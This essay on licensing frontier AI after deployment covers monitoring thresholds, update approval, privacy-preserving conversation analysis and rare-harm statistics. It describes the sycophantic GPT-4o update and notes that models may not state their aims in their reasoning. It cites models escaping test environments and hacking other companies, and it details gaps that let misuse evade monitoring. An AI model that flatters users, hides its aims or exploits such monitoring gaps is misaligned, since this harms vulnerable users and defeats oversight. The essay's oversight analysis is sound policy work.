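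Averages are also a poor guide to the worst attack. One break-in that shuts down a hospital's computers may do more harm than a hundred thefts of customer lists, so the plan treats a single confirmed attack that severe as enough to act on. The person named in the plan must be able to switch off a tool at any time, including weekends and nights, without asking the product team first.

### Choosing the mental health threshold

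For mental health, the obvious indicator is the number of users who seem to be in crisis. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in a given week about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15 percent was about 1.2 million people.

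These numbers are frightening, but they don't measure harm done by the model, because many of these people would have been in crisis anyway. If the figure rose, the model might be making people ill, or more people who were already ill might be turning to it for help, which could even be a good sign. The indicator in the table avoids this ambiguity by looking only at conversations in which the user is already in crisis and measuring whether the replies made things worse.

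If the same 0.15 percent of the imaginary service's users showed signs of suicidal planning each week, that would be about 150,000 people. If each had one such conversation, 4,500 people would get a harmful reply at a rate of 3 percent, and 6,000 would at 4 percent. An increase of one percentage point, which would look trivial in a test report, would therefore affect another 1,500 people every week. Investigators could not detect the increase from any single death, because they can rarely tell whether one person would have lived without the chatbot.

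Even clinicians often disagree about how to grade a reply. In OpenAI's 2025 work, they agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time. The plan therefore needs a written grading guide, with examples, that stays the same from month to month. It should also score long conversations separately, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on. Even then, the indicator would miss a person who talks to the model every night and slowly stops seeing friends, because no individual reply looks bad.

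### No agreed way to measure

Developers have no standard methods to copy when they write such plans. NIST AI 800-4, a 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on monitoring AI systems in use, described a field that had not agreed on any. An American aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, can look up the 13 events it must report. Two AI developers might both announce that 3 percent of replies were harmful but define "harmful" quite differently.

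An authority could wait for standards, but that might take years. It could also prescribe its own methods now, at the risk of prescribing bad ones. As a compromise, it could let each developer use its own method, provided the developer publishes the method and applies it to a shared set of test conversations. If one company's graders flag 30 of those conversations and another's flag 60, the authority can roughly compare their figures.

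A developer that must act when an indicator crosses a threshold has an incentive to change how the indicator is measured. If it retrains the classifier that finds users in crisis to catch only the most explicit cases, or makes the grading guide more lenient, the reported rate may fall even though the replies have not changed. The license should require approval for changes to the measuring tools, and the developer should run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks.

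### What existing and proposed rules require

No known rule in force or before Congress requires a full plan of this kind, though several contain parts of one. The California, New York and Illinois laws all center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares three competing federal bills and finds that they share a similar structure, with a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations, and power to block dangerous models.

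| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main duties that bear on a model in use |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary way to comply with binding EU law | Monitor the model, report serious incidents, and normally update the risk report on the most capable models at least every six months |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Follow a published safety framework and review it yearly, report critical incidents |
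| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports |
| Illinois law | Enacted | Transparency, safety framework, incident reports |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | Risk report every six months, yearly certification, incident reports, outside evaluation |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Evaluation by outside organizations, approval before release |
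| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Meet government safety standards, report incidents, obey emergency orders |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed in the House | Evaluation by outside organizations, without binding federal safety standards |

MONITOR is the only one of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues considered the SAFE AI Act stronger overall because it would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models improve. But most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, by which time a developer might have replaced its models more than once.

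These rules have gaps, as the two worked hazards show. Most of the rules would require a developer to consider cyberattacks, but California's SB 53 is an odd exception. It counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk when the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Its list of forbidden assistance covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a model that helps a human hacker may not be covered. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) added cyber to that list.

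Mental health is covered much less well, largely because of the "single incident" condition in the California and New York laws. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, these laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage come from one incident. The usual minimum is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Sixty suicides in sixty homes would not qualify, because each would be a separate incident far below that minimum. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June, left out the single-incident condition. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, as *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts, and its July text put the condition back.

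Congress may address some of this harm through other laws. Schiff has dealt with children's emotional reliance on chatbots in a separate bill (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026). Using a separate bill may be sensible, since protecting children from chatbots is more popular than licensing. But the regulator with the best access to a model might then have no duty to look at the harm that affects the most users.

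The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act named threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security when they announced it, and did not mention mental health (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Representative Sara Jacobs). The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, but a user harmed in a private conversation is not clearly a third party.

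The EU code comes closest to covering both hazards. It requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also mentions public mental health as an example of a further risk for developers to consider. A cautious developer would monitor mental health, but a less cautious one could decide the risk was not "systemic" and leave it out.

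The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June covers only the four risks named in Amodei's essay, on the grounds that the harm would be severe and hard to reverse. That standard is reasonable for deciding when a government may block a model, because blocking is drastic, but it is a poor basis for deciding what to monitor. Monitoring imposes little burden by comparison, and the authority can respond to a smaller harm with a smaller correction.

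Six-monthly risk reports suit questions such as whether the newest models have become better at biology, but they are too infrequent to catch short failures as they happen. A failure could begin in July, harm people for three weeks and be fixed in August, all between a June report and a December one. The plan in the table therefore includes weekly indicators, which the six-monthly reports can summarize.

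Anthropic later turned its framework into a draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. The imaginary service would pass its $150 million cyber threshold long before the government could block anything under such a law. Any response to harm between those two thresholds would depend on the developer following its own plan, or on a license that lets the authority order milder corrections.

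### Four things that change after approval

So far the plan has been based on a model that doesn't change. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), an early blueprint for approving frontier models, had two main gates, one before large-scale training and one before deployment, with monitoring afterward. But the model people use a few months after deployment may differ from the one that was approved.

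For a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers, at least four things can change. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and further training alters them. The instructions are text the developer places before every conversation, for example to set the model's tone, and the developer can rewrite them in minutes. Filters are classifiers that block dangerous requests or replies. Tools, such as web search or email, let the model act outside the conversation.

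The simplest rule, requiring approval for every change, would overwhelm the authority, though it would prevent developers from slipping a dangerous update past it. If five developers each made 20 changes a week to their instructions, filters and tools, the authority would receive 100 applications a week, many of them for one altered sentence. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) noted that a similar approval gate would bind only as far as the government's testing center had the staff and tools to keep up. Developers should also fix their filters the same day a new jailbreak spreads, and waiting for approval would give attackers more time to use it.

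The authority could instead approve only material changes, those big enough to affect safety. Aviation regulators work this way, giving major design changes more scrutiny than minor ones. It is difficult to decide which changes are material, and the developer usually decides first. Regulators approved Boeing's changes to the 737, including the MCAS flight-control software, as an amendment to a certificate from 1967.

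The lightest option is notification. The developer tells the authority what it changed and when, but doesn't wait for an answer, so notification doesn't prevent a harmful update from going out. It takes little effort and creates a record, which is very useful when someone later asks why complaints started on a particular day.

### The update that flattered everyone

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is a good test of these options. The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together weakened the signal that had kept the model from telling people what they wanted to hear.

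The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the release checks included no test for excessive flattery, and OpenAI decided to release the update based on the test and trial results. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25.

Over the weekend, users posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health. Late Sunday, the company changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

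If OpenAI had needed approval for every change, the authority would have received an application showing good test results and happy users, and would probably have approved it. The only contrary evidence was the testers' unease. A regulator with no interest in keeping users engaged might have taken their unease more seriously, but only if the application had to include it. The same rule would also have delayed Sunday night's repair, unless the license had an emergency exception.

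Whether the update needed approval would have depended on how the license defined a material change. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance, so a rule based on the developer's own judgment would not have required approval. Current definitions have similar gaps. Anthropic would require a new system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks, when a model is materially more capable in one of the four covered categories or has materially weaker safeguards in one of them. A model that has started to flatter users meets neither condition. Under the July FRONTIER Act, later modifications count toward the training computation that makes something a frontier model, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). That helps decide who is covered, but a small amount of retraining can change a model's character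 without adding much computation.

Notification would not have prevented the release either, but it would have given the authority and businesses that used the model a date and a description of the update to compare with the complaints. As it was, OpenAI admitted that its release notes had included too little about the changes.

None of the options would reliably have caught the update, because nobody was measuring what went wrong. A developer with the mental health indicator in its plan would have had a better chance. It could have tested the new version on a fixed set of crisis conversations, then released it to 1 percent of users for a week. In the imaginary service, that is a million people, about 1,500 of them in crisis. A rise in harmful replies from 3 to 4 percent would mean 60 cases instead of 45, which is barely enough to notice, but an update as bad as OpenAI's might well have caused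 a much larger rise. OpenAI did run a trial like this, but its indicator was user approval, and flattering replies score well on that measure.

### Sorting changes by kind

A workable license condition would classify updates by what they change, so that less depends on how important the developer thinks they are. The developer would need approval before adding tools that let the model act in the world or loosening filters for any hazard in the plan. If it retrained the weights or rewrote the model's instructions, it would run the plan's tests and a small trial and notify the authority, which could object before the full rollout. The developer could tighten filters or return to an approved version immediately and notify the authority afterward. It would still need to record tighter filters, because one that blocks every mention of suicide may cut off people who are asking for help.

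The US drug regulator already does something similar. A drugmaker that changes its manufacturing must wait for approval, give notice before distributing the product, or mention the change in a yearly report, depending on how the change is likely to affect the product. Manufacturers of medical devices that contain AI can also get a plan for future changes approved in advance. The plan specifies what the company may alter and which tests the altered version must pass. Such plans suit AI models quite well, since developers know they will retrain their models but not exactly how.

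Small changes also accumulate. Suppose the license counts a rise of half a percentage point in the rate of harmful replies as material. Ten updates that each add 0.2 points would all fall below that threshold, but together they would raise the rate from 3 to 5 percent. The developer should therefore compare each new version with the version the authority approved, as well as with the previous one.

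Deployers also make changes. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Very few deployers will ever get near that threshold, but a bank that gives an assistant access to customers' accounts creates a serious hazard with almost no computation. The license would therefore have to require the developer to impose some conditions on deployers by contract, such as an obligation to report new tools.

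### Models that never leave the company

A rule that requires approval before release doesn't by itself cover a model used only inside the company that developed it. Such a model may be more capable than anything on sale and have fewer filters. It has far fewer users, but some of them may be AI agents with access to the company's code and computers. In announcing the SAFE AI Act, Jacobs complained about models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems, which a model can do without being released.

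The proposals differ on how to treat models used inside the company. The SAFE AI Act would require testing before internal as well as external deployment, according to Hashim and colleagues. California's law already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they arrange another schedule. Anthropic would include internal models in the six-monthly reports only if they are substantially riskier than those offered to customers, and the company would make that comparison itself. A license that applied to training, like Salvador's first gate, would cover an internal model from the start.

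The monitoring plan for such a model could probably leave out mental health. The indicators might include the number of times an agent tried to use a computer without permission, and a single successful attempt should be enough to reach the threshold.

### Who would need a license, and who benefits

The objection that licensing would entrench the current leaders is strongest for start-ups, which may be unable to afford evaluators, lawyers and monitoring staff. OpenAI strengthened the objection when it openly advocated licenses for powerful models in 2023, an episode that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* mentions.

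Supporters reply that a start-up wouldn't need a license. Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers whose models take more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The July FRONTIER Act based its higher tiers on spending over three years, including spending by affiliated companies, so a developer could not avoid them by moving work into a subsidiary. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, argued in a release from Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, that the bill would apply to a "handful of companies" and leave smaller innovators free to build.

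This works for the start-up but doesn't help a company that has just grown past the threshold. Monitoring that costs $50 million a year would take 5 percent of a $1 billion research budget but only 0.1 percent of a $50 billion one. Gradual tiers soften the jump, as do penalties that grow with revenue, which Anthropic proposes. The June federal draft had a flat penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That penalty would hurt a newcomer but barely affect a very large company.

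Size thresholds also weaken safety because they exempt small companies, even those with dangerous models. Anthropic concedes that training a dangerous model may take less computation over time and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. The authority would then have to test models from companies that the spending thresholds were meant to exempt.

Update control can favor incumbents too. A company with an approved model can improve it through a long series of small changes, while a newcomer with an equally good model has to go through the full review before it can sell anything. Boeing, for example, relied on one type certificate for more than half a century. An authority could narrow that advantage by setting itself a deadline for decisions on new models and by making every license expire after, say, two years, so that old models have to meet the same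 standard as new ones.

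## Collecting evidence from use while protecting privacy

The indicators in a monitoring plan have to come from real conversations, and the hypothetical service in the worked examples handles 50 million of them a day. At two minutes each, reviewing one day's conversations would take about 200,000 people a full shift. Most users also wouldn't want reviewers reading what they tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' secrets. Software therefore has to review most of the conversations, and the license has to specify what the software records, how long the developer keeps it and who may look at it.

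### The path of one conversation

Suppose a user asks the service for help getting into a company's network. One classifier scores the request before the model answers, and another scores the answer. The developer needs both scores because the hacking indicator counts only cases where the model gave working help. The automated methods listed in OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also include blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files.

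A classifier detects only what its developers trained it to detect, and it produces many false alarms when the harm is rare. It can also miss context. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, a classifier meant to detect people seeking help with nuclear weapons flagged some conversations about Middle East news. The mistake became clear when a model reviewed several flagged conversations together.

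Some evidence appears only when an account's conversations are examined together. One request to scan a network is ordinary work for a security professional, but an account that makes this request for forty unrelated companies in one night probably doesn't belong to one. The developer therefore needs a running count of such requests for each account as well as a score for each conversation.

The developer also draws a random sample to find problems that nobody thought to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways the team at Anthropic did this. Sampling from all conversations gives each conversation the same chance of being selected, whatever its length. Sampling from all the model's replies makes a conversation with 100 replies 100 times as likely to be selected as a conversation with one. Sampling replies suits the mental health indicator, because safeguards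 can weaken as a conversation goes on, but analysts must then correct for the surplus of long conversations before they report a rate.

User feedback costs little to collect, and a user who reports a bad answer gives staff a reason to look at that answer. Feedback is least useful for the two hazards in the plan, because a hacker won't report a model for helping, and users in OpenAI's trial seemed to like the flattering version of GPT-4o.

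When the model works as an agent, running code or operating a computer, the developer can log every command, file and website. The log shows what the model did, which a conversation often doesn't, but one task may take thousands of steps that each look harmless. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, proposed having a model summarize each interaction and then summarize the summaries, so that a reviewer can see what the steps do together. The log can also include the reasoning a model writes before it acts, although models do not always state their aims there.

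Human investigators handle the last stage. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence* describes how they work out what a suspicious user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who is behind the activity. They ban the accounts involved, and the company uses their findings to improve its classifiers.

### Three kinds of data and who holds them

All of this assumes that the developer runs its own service, but other organizations hold much of the relevant evidence. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts this evidence into three kinds.

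| Kind of data | Examples | Who usually holds it | How a regulator could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model integration and use | Number of users, use by industry and region | The company whose servers run the model | Regular totals, or a compulsory survey |
| Application use | What people ask for, which tools the model can use, chat logs | The deployer, and partly the company running the model | Aggregate summaries, or conversations that users agree to share |
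| Incidents and impacts | Refused requests, closed accounts, injuries, lost jobs | Developers for misuse, victims and public bodies for harm | Compulsory incident reports, surveys of affected people |

Integration data is the easiest to obtain because it contains no conversations. Britain's statistics office already receives aggregate data from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it compel businesses to answer surveys. AI companies may still resist, since figures broken down by industry would show competitors gaps in the market. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) found that governments generally had no power to demand such figures, except for competition authorities, which mostly used that power when examining mergers.

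A regulator can also ask companies to provide information voluntarily. This is quick and flexible, but the companies on good terms with the government will tend to answer most fully. A license would require the developer to answer. It wouldn't bind a cloud company or a bank that uses the model, so the law would need to cover them separately or require the developer to impose the same duty on them by contract.

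Application data is more revealing and much harder to share. Researchers built WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations, by giving people free access to OpenAI's models. Regulators could sponsor a similar project. But people behave differently when they know researchers will read their chats, and anyone planning a break-in will use another service.

Stein and colleagues warn that requiring companies to report how much misuse they find gives them a reason to look less hard. A developer that closes 10,000 accounts may look worse than one that closes 100, even if it only searched more thoroughly. The regulator would need to ask how the developer searched as well as what it found.

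Stein and colleagues most emphasize linking the three kinds of data. If break-ins at small clinics rise, incident reports alone don't show which model, if any, was involved. Integration data might show that a popular clinic-management program had recently added a model, and application data might show that strangers were getting it to reveal passwords. The regulator would then know which product needed fixing.

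### How Clio summarizes conversations

Anthropic's Clio is the best-documented system for studying conversations in bulk without having staff read them. In one of these conversations, for example, a nurse might give her name and her clinic's and ask how to report a colleague who is stealing painkillers.

A small, cheap model first reads the conversation and answers a question the analyst has chosen, such as what the user wants. Its instructions are to leave out anything that identifies a person. The nurse's conversation becomes something like "asks how to report a colleague's theft of medication".

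Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means sorts the summaries into groups. It places a chosen number of centers among the summaries, assigns each summary to the nearest center, moves each center to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The nurse's summary probably ends up in a group with those of other people who want to report misconduct at work.

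Clio next discards every group with too few conversations or too few accounts. It would discard a group that contained only conversations from staff at the nurse's clinic.

For each group that remains, a more capable model reads a sample of the summaries and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. Another model then scores how well each description protects privacy, and Clio removes those that fail. A description can narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, but it fails if it points to a 15-person business. Analysts see the remaining titles, descriptions and statistics, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones.

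Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy by having Claude, Anthropic's AI model, write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94 percent of them under the right topic, compared with 5 percent expected from random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84 percent on a similar set covering 18 harmful topics, which matter more to a licensing authority. People also checked 200 summaries of real conversations and judged 96 percent accurate. The inaccurate summaries usually left out some of the topics in a long conversation.

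An automated auditor checked 5,000 real conversations for private information at successive stages. It found some in about 10 percent of the raw conversations, 1.5 percent of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. The auditor had classified 98 percent of 1,237 test examples correctly. These are good results, but Anthropic's own models wrote the test conversations and judged the privacy, so the tests could have missed a weakness the models share.

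Clio is also cheap. The team estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices. At that rate, the imaginary service could process all 50 million of its daily conversations for about $24,000 a day, or $9 million a year. Processing only a sample would cost far less.

Anthropic also used Clio to check its classifiers, looking for groups of conversations on which the two disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

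### What disappears with the small groups

Discarding small groups of conversations protects people like the nurse, but it also hides rare crimes. At the release level in the worked plan, the model helps with about 10 network attacks a day. Suppose Clio discards groups of fewer than 50 conversations. Even if it processed all 50 million daily conversations and put the 10 attacks in one group, it would discard that group. A week's attacks would make a group of 70, but Clio would keep it only if the attackers used enough separate accounts and the conversation summaries were similar. A random sample of 250,000 conversations would probably contain no attacks.

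The mental health indicator is barely affected because about 150,000 users are in crisis each week. Clio therefore works much better for common harms than for rare ones, and Tamkin and colleagues concede that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. ASIAS, the aviation program that pools airlines' data, has a similar limit.

For safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check, and a few authorized staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Clio helped the company find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but many accounts were asking for keywords on the same topic. Staff investigated before banning the accounts, because Anthropic does not act automatically on Clio's groups.

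Anthropic has, in effect, two systems under one name. One has strong privacy protection and can supply reports to a regulator or the public. The other might find a rare attacker but protects users much less. A license that required only "privacy-preserving monitoring" would let the developer choose either one. A better license would require aggregate reports for common harms and, for rare and severe ones, classifiers on every conversation, with tightly controlled human review.

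### Outside researchers and rival systems

By August 2026, Anthropic had renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and tried letting outside researchers use it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. The researchers wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran the analysis and gave them the resulting groups and percentages. They could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic altered or removed less than 5 percent of the groups in each study, mostly because those groups described how users had got around its safeguards.

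In this case, Anthropic chose who took part and made the final decision on what to withhold. A regulator could use much the same arrangement, but it shouldn't leave those decisions to the company.

The pilot also showed that if researchers try to measure harm by asking what the model did wrong, the analysis will find a fault in every conversation, however trivial. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable". The company withheld the Oxford team's results for one entire question because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading groups. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations. The teams had first tested their questions on WildChat, but its users do more casual and creative writing than Claude's, and some questions that worked there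 failed on the Claude data.

Experts disagree about how well Clio's layers protect people. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and could not, though it linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, which will hide even more rare cases. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, exposed medical details in up to 65 percent of the test conversations they targeted on a local copy of Clio. They argue that the Imperial audit did not adequately rule out their attack. Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult for what it would yield.

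Researchers at Google have tried to provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on a model following its instructions. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, used differential privacy, which adds random noise to an analysis so that no single record can change the published result much. Let *x* and *x′* be two datasets that differ by one conversation, *M* the noisy analysis and *E* any set of possible results. The analysis must satisfy:

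Pr[*M*(*x*) in *E*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) in *E*] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, adding the nurse's conversation makes any given result at most about 10.5 percent more likely, so the published results reveal very little about her.

URANIA adds noise when it places the group centers, counts the conversations in each group and counts keywords. It also skips small groups. For each sampled conversation, a model chooses up to five keywords from a prepared list, which has about 200 entries in some versions. Another model writes the group's description from the most common keywords alone. This limits what can leak, but it probably makes a new kind of misuse harder to recognize, because the list may have no word for it.

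The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so for someone who has 30 conversations with the model, the 10.5 percent limit compounds to a factor of about 20. To protect people who rely heavily on a chatbot, a regulator would have to ask for a guarantee that covers all of a user's conversations together. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes another system, which runs the analysis inside sealed hardware and lets outsiders inspect how it processes the data. A regulator could then check a company's privacy promises itself.

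### The objection to searching everyone's conversations

Many people dislike having their conversations monitored, however well the system protects privacy. In 2025, OpenAI disclosed in a post about mental health that it scanned conversations and might refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism that people were furious. Stein and Dunlop, who favor monitoring, warn that government scanning of people's chats limits political freedom, and they compare it to the widely criticized proposal to scan WhatsApp messages.

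Mass review can do damage even if nobody abuses it. Someone who thinks the police might see a conversation may not ask about an abortion, an immigration problem or a protest. A monitoring system is also easy to repurpose. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about politics and voting, then ran Clio on them to look for election interference. Anthropic's purpose was legitimate, but a government that wanted to find its critics could also start by picking out political conversations.

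One way to address privacy concerns is to give the regulator only aggregate statistics. It would learn, for example, that the share of harmful replies to users in crisis had risen from 3 to 4 percent, without ever receiving a transcript. This would ease much of the worry about officials reading private chats, but less of the worry about the company, whose staff can still trace the results of safety searches to particular accounts.

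Short retention helps with both, because nobody can leak, steal or demand a deleted conversation. A license might require the developer to delete ordinary conversations after 30 days and keep only flagged ones for longer. But this could delete evidence of harms that take longer to notice, since a victim may discover a break-in months after it began, and a user may lose touch with reality over a year. The developer could keep the classifier scores after deleting the text, which would preserve evidence of gradual changes.

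The third protection is to let investigators open a conversation only with cause. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), the company gives user data to governments only in response to valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury. *Our commitment to community safety* also commits OpenAI to notifying the police on its own initiative when conversations suggest an imminent and credible risk to others, and the company decides what is credible.

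A company can change its privacy policy at any time, so a licensing law should set the privacy rules. The law could require investigators to record a reason before opening a conversation, and let an outside body review the record of searches. It should also limit what the government may do with the evidence, because AI users deserve a promise at least as firm as the one the FAA gives airlines that share flight data.

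These protections will not satisfy someone who objects to software examining private conversations at all. Monitoring on this scale requires software to examine them, and legislators should admit that when they vote for a licensing law.

### How three bugs went unexplained for weeks

Limits on staff access also have a drawback, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* shows. On August 5, 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8 percent of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. Two more bugs followed on August 25 and 26. One sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other interfered with how the model selected its next word.

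On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the routing error much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

Users had complained since early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation late in the month and deployed a fix for the routing error on September 4, 30 days after the error began. The company's evaluations had missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also slowed the diagnosis. Engineers needed to see the bad conversations to reproduce the bugs, but they had only limited access to conversations that users had not reported. Each bug also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another.

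The overall rate understated the effect on some users, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up questions sent there too. About 30 percent of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. A monitoring plan should therefore count users with repeated failures as well as the share of failed requests.

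These bugs made answers worse, and Anthropic did not link them to any serious harm, but a similar fault could weaken a model's refusals. Such a fault could also fall outside the rules for updates, because the routing error did not change the model or its instructions, filters or tools. The developer's log should therefore include changes to the servers and software that run the model. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change because it had no clear way to match reports to recent changes.

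The company developed more sensitive evaluations, decided to run them continuously on the live service, and promised better tools for investigating feedback without sacrificing privacy. It did not open up users' conversations. Continuous testing is a particularly good idea because the test questions contain no one's private information. With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, about eight in every 1,000 test questions would have reached the wrong servers. If such tests can't explain a fault, a license could let a few named engineers examine a sample of affected conversations for a limited time.

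### Where the developer cannot see

Open-weight models leave the largest gap in monitoring. When a business runs one on rented servers, the cloud company could in principle collect some evidence, although its customers expect confidentiality. Stein and colleagues point out that collecting data at scale becomes very difficult when people run the model on their own machines, because the hosts are so small and scattered. A license could require monitoring of the developer's own hosted version and perhaps of large cloud services. It could not cover a hacker running a copy at home, so the authority would have to decide before release whether it could accept this limit.

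Business customers are another gap. Anthropic's pilot left out everyone on its Team and Enterprise plans, as well as customers whose software connects to Claude directly. The company's safety searches cover some of those direct connections but exclude certain trusted organizations with zero-retention agreements, under which Anthropic does not store their conversations. Hospitals have good reasons to want such an agreement, but a criminal posing as a trustworthy business might also seek one to avoid the searches.

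Some monitoring is still possible when the text is deleted, since a classifier can score an exchange as it happens and save only the alarm. *Anthropic Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* (2026), a blog post by the security firm Security Arsenal, reports that Anthropic introduced a service in September 2026 that combines zero retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Without the text, though, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether an alarm was false.

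Deployers and developers often see different parts of the same event. If a bank's assistant is tricked into proposing a fraudulent transfer, the developer may have the text of the conversation but not know who the customer was or whether the money moved. The bank knows both, but it can't see whether the same trick is working at other banks. The license could require a shared reference number for each exchange, and the developer's contracts could require deployers to include that number when they report bad outcomes.

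An attacker can also divide a task among many accounts, using one to ask how a login system works, another to request code that tests passwords, and a third to get help making the code run faster. Clio works well for detecting many accounts that make the same request, but these requests differ and would probably fall into separate groups. The developer could link the accounts through payment details or internet addresses, but this would further reduce privacy.

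If the attacker uses three companies' models, no developer can see the whole plan. AI companies share some information about risks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that announced plans in 2026 to include more outsiders, according to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*. A regulator could go further by pooling reports from every licensed developer, as ASIAS does for airlines, but investigators would need some identifying details to link the three requests to one person. The companies might instead exchange coded versions of payment details. The codes would match if the same card was used at two companies, but they wouldn't reveal the card number.

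## Measuring rare harms and spotting an increase

The monitoring plan for the imaginary service requires its developer to notice when the rate of bad conversations rises from 2 in 10 million to 4 in 10 million. The developer gets its counts from classifiers and samples, but counts of rare events are easy to misread. The developer may therefore miss a real increase, or spend the year investigating increases that never happened.

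A service ten times as large as the earlier one would have 500 million conversations a day. If 1 in 100,000 were harmful, there would be 5,000 harmful conversations a day. Both the volume and the harm rate are invented. The developer would know the volume but would have to estimate the harm rate.

### What a clean test proves

Even if none of 10,000 test conversations before release is harmful, a model that handles 500 million conversations a day could still produce 150,000 harmful ones daily. This estimate uses the rule of three, a shortcut from drug safety. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably no higher than 3/*n*, which here is 3 in 10,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule in the medical literature to 1975.

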